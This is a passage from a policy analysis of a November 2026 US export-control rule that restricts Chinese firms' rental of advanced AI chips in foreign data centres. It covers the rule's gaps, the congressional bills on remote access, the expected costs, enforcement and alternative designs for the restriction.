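The legal doubts also apply to the new provision. WilmerHale think the rule appears to claim wider powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law on which the export regulations rest, because it controls a service that a foreign company provides from its own building. A data centre operator could challenge it on that basis. BIS would presumably answer that it is still regulating American-controlled chips and the conditions on which people may hold them, as it did when it barred certain nationals from using exported computers. That argument is stronger for chips that a supplier ships after November with a written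 warning than for chips that arrived years ago without one.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, an unusual arrangement that WilmerHale took as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called the rule the most significant expansion of controls on advanced computing so far under the Trump administration. Moonshot abandoned its $150 million contract in Indonesia, which suggests that at least one customer took the rule seriously early on.

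### Rentals the rule doesn't reach

The rule's largest omission is data centres in the United States. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia is never exported, so a Chinese company that can no longer rent 10,000 B200s in Malaysia could, under this rule, rent them in Virginia instead. An American provider might refuse for its own reasons, and other laws still restrict work for listed companies or weapons programmes. But the omission is strange if the aim is to keep this computing power from Chinese developers, because the United States has the most of it.

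A developer could also rent below the threshold from several unconnected providers. Renting 757 H100s from each of eight providers would give it just over 6,000. If spreading the run over eight sites loses a third of the compute, as Epoch AI's review suggests, the developer would still get the equivalent of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, nearly four times DeepSeek-V3's total. BIS might argue that training one model across the sites makes them "linked data centers", but the definition seems to be meant for a provider's own network, and no provider would see the other seven rentals. Seferis and Fist's central reporting body would address this problem, but the November rule doesn't create one.

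The presumption of knowledge applies when a data centre won't answer questions, but not when it questions its customers and they lie convincingly about who owns them. If a Chinese developer rents through a Japanese company whose real backers don't appear in any register, both the data centre and its supplier may honestly believe that the data centre has no restricted customers. The supplier then lacks knowledge, so the licence requirement doesn't apply to its shipment.

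The rule does not cover permitted chips, no matter how many are used. 257,000 V100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days and would count as zero aggregate TPP, although nobody is likely to try this. Huawei's overseas cloud is a more realistic alternative, despite the warning about Ascend chips in BIS's May 2025 guidance.

### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would address the gap for American data centres. It passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access, meaning the use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere else, to the activities that BIS can regulate. BIS would no longer need an export or transfer on which to impose a condition, so it could treat a rental in Virginia like one in Malaysia. The bill would also remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority for section 744.24.

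It would not by itself restrict any rental, because BIS would still have to write a rule specifying which chips, customers and quantities need a licence. BIS's options would depend largely on how the final text defines remote access. If the definition covers any use of a controlled item by a foreign customer, BIS could adopt a filter based only on chip type or extend the 12 million threshold to American data centres. If it covers only dangerous uses, such as training a model that helps to build weapons, BIS would first have to show what customers were doing. It would then need to recognise workloads, a problem that section 744.24 mostly avoids.

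A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, relies on voluntary reporting by cloud providers. Their reports could give the government a better idea of who rents barred chips, which it seemed not to know in the summer of 2026. But a provider with something to hide could choose not to report, and the information alone wouldn't stop a rental.

The Remote Access Security Act had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed the new rule on 18 November. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it and repeat the House vote. Until Congress acts, a Chinese company's access to 1,000 H100s depends partly on whether the chips are in the United States.

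## What analysts and industry expect a restriction to cost

The House first passed a bill on remote access in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Most people in the debate since then have accepted that Chinese companies gain from renting barred chips, but they disagree about what the United States would lose by stopping the rentals. What they have published on those losses is mostly expert judgement, and the few numbers come from press reports and company accounts.

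### The case against a country-wide restriction

In 2023, researchers at two think tanks, CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considered a rule very similar to the chip-type filter. It would have controlled access by anyone in China to any chip covered by 3A090 or 4A090. CSET advised against it, partly because it would have had to rely on controls over US persons. No other country has equivalent controls, so American providers would have borne most of the cost while foreign rivals could keep serving customers in China.

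CSET gave the same advice in a comment to BIS on the October 2023 chip rule. It expected a restriction to send customers to foreign providers, speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and leave the US knowing less about Chinese AI development. It also thought the benefit would be small, because few Chinese companies would want American clouds while the chips available in China were not far behind. CSET made this guess about demand before journalists had reported most of the large rentals.

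The CSET and CNAS researchers preferred the narrower aim of stopping American clouds from serving China's military, security and intelligence services on any chip. Congress had given BIS clear authority for this in December 2022. But identifying these customers is difficult. CSET warned that it is "nearly impossible to confidently assert" that a Chinese company is purely commercial, because Beijing encourages companies to share technology with the armed forces.

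Heim and Egan also opposed a country-wide ban, for the different reason that a provider can cut off rented chips, so a government can wait for evidence of danger before restricting them. Exported chips can be stockpiled, and a buyer could collect a thousand H100s in small lots and put them all in one military cluster. Heim and Egan recommended refusing large amounts of compute only to companies on the Entity List, and extending the restriction to a whole country if new models turned out to be dangerous. They expected American developers to build each new generation of models first and report their safety tests to the government under President Biden's executive order, which would give officials time to act.

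These recommendations date from 2023, and some of the conditions behind them have changed. President Trump revoked the order that required the test reports. Estimates of Chinese rentals now start at several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, too many to call minimal. Heim and Egan also wrote that existing models had not yet shown serious security risks, but by 2026 the government evidently thought some models were dangerous enough to control. That year, the Commerce Secretary told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere.

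Providers can cut off access in seconds, but governments act more slowly. The US government took almost three years after Heim and Egan's comment to restrict these rentals, and then gave existing operators 90 days to get a licence. The 2023 papers shouldn't be read as verdicts on the November 2026 rule, which includes a quantity threshold and customer checks, both of which Heim and Egan wanted, but applies them to whole countries.

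### The case for treating rentals like sales

Supporters of a restriction first argue that export rules should be consistent. Tan explains that if a Chinese company may not buy a chip, it makes little sense to let the company use the same chip over the internet. Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act in the House, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. The idea has support in both parties. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names two Republicans and two Democrats behind the Senate version.

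But the government could also treat sales and rentals alike by allowing more of both, and it has moved towards allowing more sales by considering licences for the H200. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises that decision for giving China high-end chips it would not otherwise have. Heim and Egan's point about accumulation is also a reason to be stricter about sales. The case for restricting rentals therefore depends a good deal on how much computing power they add.

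The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that rentals could increase China's access to AI computing by at least 60 percent in 2026. It uses King's lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents rented, which implies that China has about 1.1 million from other sources. ChinaTalk's median estimates are higher for both, at about 1.03 million rented and 1.8 million from other sources, and also give an increase of almost 60 percent. Combining King's rental figure with ChinaTalk's figure for other sources gives an increase of 38 percent.

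In an open letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and signatories from three other organisations argued that the Chinese military benefits from commercial AI (ARI, 2026). They cited a CSET study of thousands of AI-related contracts with the Chinese military, which found that close to three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. This is good evidence against restricting only known military suppliers, but it doesn't show that the suppliers trained their products on rented chips. To support that claim, the letter relies on press reports about Tencent and iFLYTEK, a Chinese company under US sanctions.

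The letter adds that Chinese models compete with American ones for customers around the world. Tan reports that other supporters make the same argument, fearing that rented chips help Chinese developers catch up sooner and perhaps more cheaply. Nvidia replies that access to American computing keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Both could be right, because Nvidia and Oracle earn money when ByteDance rents chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to compete with the models it trains. But protecting American AI companies is a commercial aim, and the more supporters rely on it, the more easily Beijing can dismiss the security argument.

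A chip list is also easier for a provider to apply than a judgement about how customers use the chips. IAPS wants the bill to cover only items on the Commerce Control List, so that the government doesn't gain power over ordinary software. It also points out a gap in the Senate version, which covers IaaS but not managed platforms. On a managed platform, the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies the data and settings. The customer may never choose a chip, so a provider that checked only orders for particular chips could miss the training.

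### Who would pay

Nvidia lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Its forecasts do not suggest that it expects to lose much. The day after BIS announced the November rule, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the financial year ending in January 2028 from 70 to 75 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia interim CEO insists it’s ‘business as usual’ after Jensen Huang’s departure*. Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, but that assumption may not exclude sales to a Malaysian cloud that serves ByteDance.

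A rough calculation also suggests a modest loss. Datasection agreed to pay around $26,000 per H100-equivalent for its B300 servers. At that price, all the hardware that Chinese companies are estimated to rent abroad would cost $17 billion to $26 billion. That equals two to three weeks of Nvidia's data-centre sales, based on the $107.6 billion it reported for a single quarter. Other customers would probably buy most of the chips that Chinese companies could no longer rent.

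Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia have more to lose. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) gives the example of DayOne, a Singapore company that obtained about $3.67 billion in October to expand in Johor. Its largest customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance, provided 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and its two largest together provided 84.3 percent. If the largest customer left, DayOne would still have to repay its lenders. Operators that also serve large American technology companies could replace lost Chinese business more easily.

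Some of this loss might have happened without the rule. In early November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Tom's Hardware). One reaction, quoted in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), was "It will definitely hurt business."

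A broader law could also affect American universities. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, which discusses the bills introduced in 2024, warns that universities might need licences before foreign students could use controlled chips or cloud services. It notes that 83 percent of the doctorates international students earned in 2021 were in science and engineering, but doesn't estimate the licences' cost. The effect on universities would depend on how BIS used its new authority. A rule covering every foreign person's access could affect a French doctoral student in Michigan, whereas the November rule doesn't affect American data centres or individual students.

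China objected to the November rule immediately. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised unspecified measures in response, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Tan takes the risk of retaliation seriously because China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American weapons makers depend. Retaliation is probably the largest potential harm and the hardest to estimate, because Beijing could retaliate over tariffs or chip sales anyway.

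Singapore responded more mildly. Two of its ministries said they were studying the rule, helping affected companies, and talking to US officials about trusted access for Singaporean firms, according to Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*, which cites Al Jazeera.

### Would customers switch to Chinese chips?

Chinese companies would have trouble replacing their rentals with Chinese hardware. By legal performance ratings, they would need about 1.3 million of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs to match rentals equivalent to 670,000 H100s. DeepSeek's planned installation in Inner Mongolia, which is large by Chinese standards, would have at least 160,000 chips. The rentals also equal about three-quarters of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total Chinese-made computing power. In the near term, the companies would more likely look for American data centres, smaller rentals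 or intermediaries.

CSET's concern about Chinese self-sufficiency applies over a longer period. Losing access to rented chips would increase demand for Huawei's, but Huawei is already short of supply, so its prices would rise before its output did. Higher profits could eventually pay for more factories. However, Tan notes that Beijing already requires technology companies to use more domestic chips, so China would be building up its chip industry with or without a cloud restriction.

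Tan fears that the cost of checking customers could push foreign data centre operators towards Chinese chips, and that Chinese technical standards might follow. Southeast Asia's market for space in shared data centres is expected to grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. But Tan concedes that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export. An operator in Johor that wanted to avoid American paperwork in 2026 would have struggled to find enough of Huawei's Ascend chips. If Huawei can supply them in 2029, American companies might lose a lot of business because of the same paperwork.

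This also affects when to impose a restriction. Tan reports the argument that Washington can use cloud controls only once, so it should save them for a more dangerous moment. Heim and Egan, by contrast, value rentals because a provider can stop and restart them. A provider can restore access, but customers who have bought other hardware may not return. A restriction therefore has the most effect while Chinese chips are scarce, and waiting until they are easier to get would weaken it.

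### Can BIS enforce it?

According to Tan, assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, show that BIS is already stretched thin enforcing hardware controls. Rentals are harder to inspect because a customer can change without any chip moving. The November rule saves BIS staff time by leaving most of the checking to suppliers and data centres, but BIS still has to find the companies that check badly or lie.

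The host country may be able to help inspectors. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An inspector could use those records to compare the chips a company bought with the chips it was running, but not to identify who was renting them.

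Enforcement depends on whether officials want to act as well as on how many inspectors they have. Megaspeed was a prominent buyer of Nvidia chips, purchasing more than $4.8 billion worth over two years, according to The Tech Portal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to the company, which denies diverting chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid damaging relations with Beijing, according to Global News.

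### Watching rented chips

CSET listed lost visibility as a drawback of restricting rentals, as did Heim and Egan. Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect intelligence about foreigners abroad from US cloud providers. Agencies might learn how much compute a Chinese developer was using, when it started a large run, or possibly what it was building.

How much they would learn depends on where the customer rents. Chinese companies seem to prefer third countries, and Tan suspects this is partly because Washington has more power to collect intelligence at home. A Chinese developer renting from an Indonesian company is harder to watch than one renting from Microsoft. In August 2026, a US agency was still trying to map the overseas rentals, so any intelligence from them did not include a complete list of customers. Restricting rentals in third countries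 would therefore probably sacrifice less intelligence than restricting rentals in the United States. This is an argument for the November rule's omission of American data centres, although BIS's press release doesn't make that argument.

Licensing could preserve some visibility too. An operator that applies to serve ByteDance has to identify ByteDance to BIS, and BIS could require reports on ByteDance's use as a condition of approval. If BIS refused every application, it would learn the customers' names but little afterwards. Outsiders can't judge whether the intelligence is worth the computing power China gains, because the evidence would be classified. Relying on this intelligence also has a commercial cost, since foreign customers who expect American cloud providers to inform on them have a reason to leave.

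### Choosing whom to restrict

The costs vary a great deal with the choice of customers. The table compares four designs, all limited to barred chips.

| Design | What the provider must establish | Harmless work affected | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign users | Whether the customer is foreign | Hospitals, studios and universities worldwide | Renting through an American company |
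| Restricted-country companies | Headquarters and ultimate parent | Chinese universities and businesses of any size | Hidden ownership or intermediaries |
| Listed entities | Whether the customer or its owner is on a list | Very little outside the listed organisations | New or unlisted companies |
| Quantity threshold for all foreign users | How many barred chips each customer uses in total | Large inference and recommender services | Dividing orders among accounts or providers |

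Restricting every foreign user would require the fewest identity checks, but it would give allied governments a strong reason to support non-American suppliers. Latham & Watkins describe the House bill as giving BIS authority over remote access by foreign persons generally. The Senate version limits that authority to people and organisations connected to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

A rule for listed entities alone would cost much less, but it would have missed INF Tech. CSET's study of military suppliers also suggests that a list would leave out many companies that matter. BIS could add names, but a developer can set up a new company faster than BIS can investigate one. A narrow rule can also still provoke retaliation. In 2025, the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries, and China responded with sweeping limits on rare-earth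 exports, though American tariffs also contributed. Both sides then suspended the measures for a year.

A quantity threshold can be combined with any of the other three designs, and its cost depends mainly on its level. Tan suggests BIS could examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train a frontier model. If that means 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the threshold would be about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the limit in the November rule. It would cover Tencent's 100,000 GPUs from Oracle and perhaps its chips from Datasection, but not INF Tech or the 8,000 chips Moonshot discussed renting in Europe. Very few harmless customers would need a licence, but a Chinese company could still repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in days without one.

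BIS could start with a high threshold and lower it if Chinese developers began to do more with less compute. But customers would have an incentive to sign contracts before each change. The Tech Portal, citing Reuters, reported that Chinese AI companies were already trying to secure overseas capacity in the days before the November rule.
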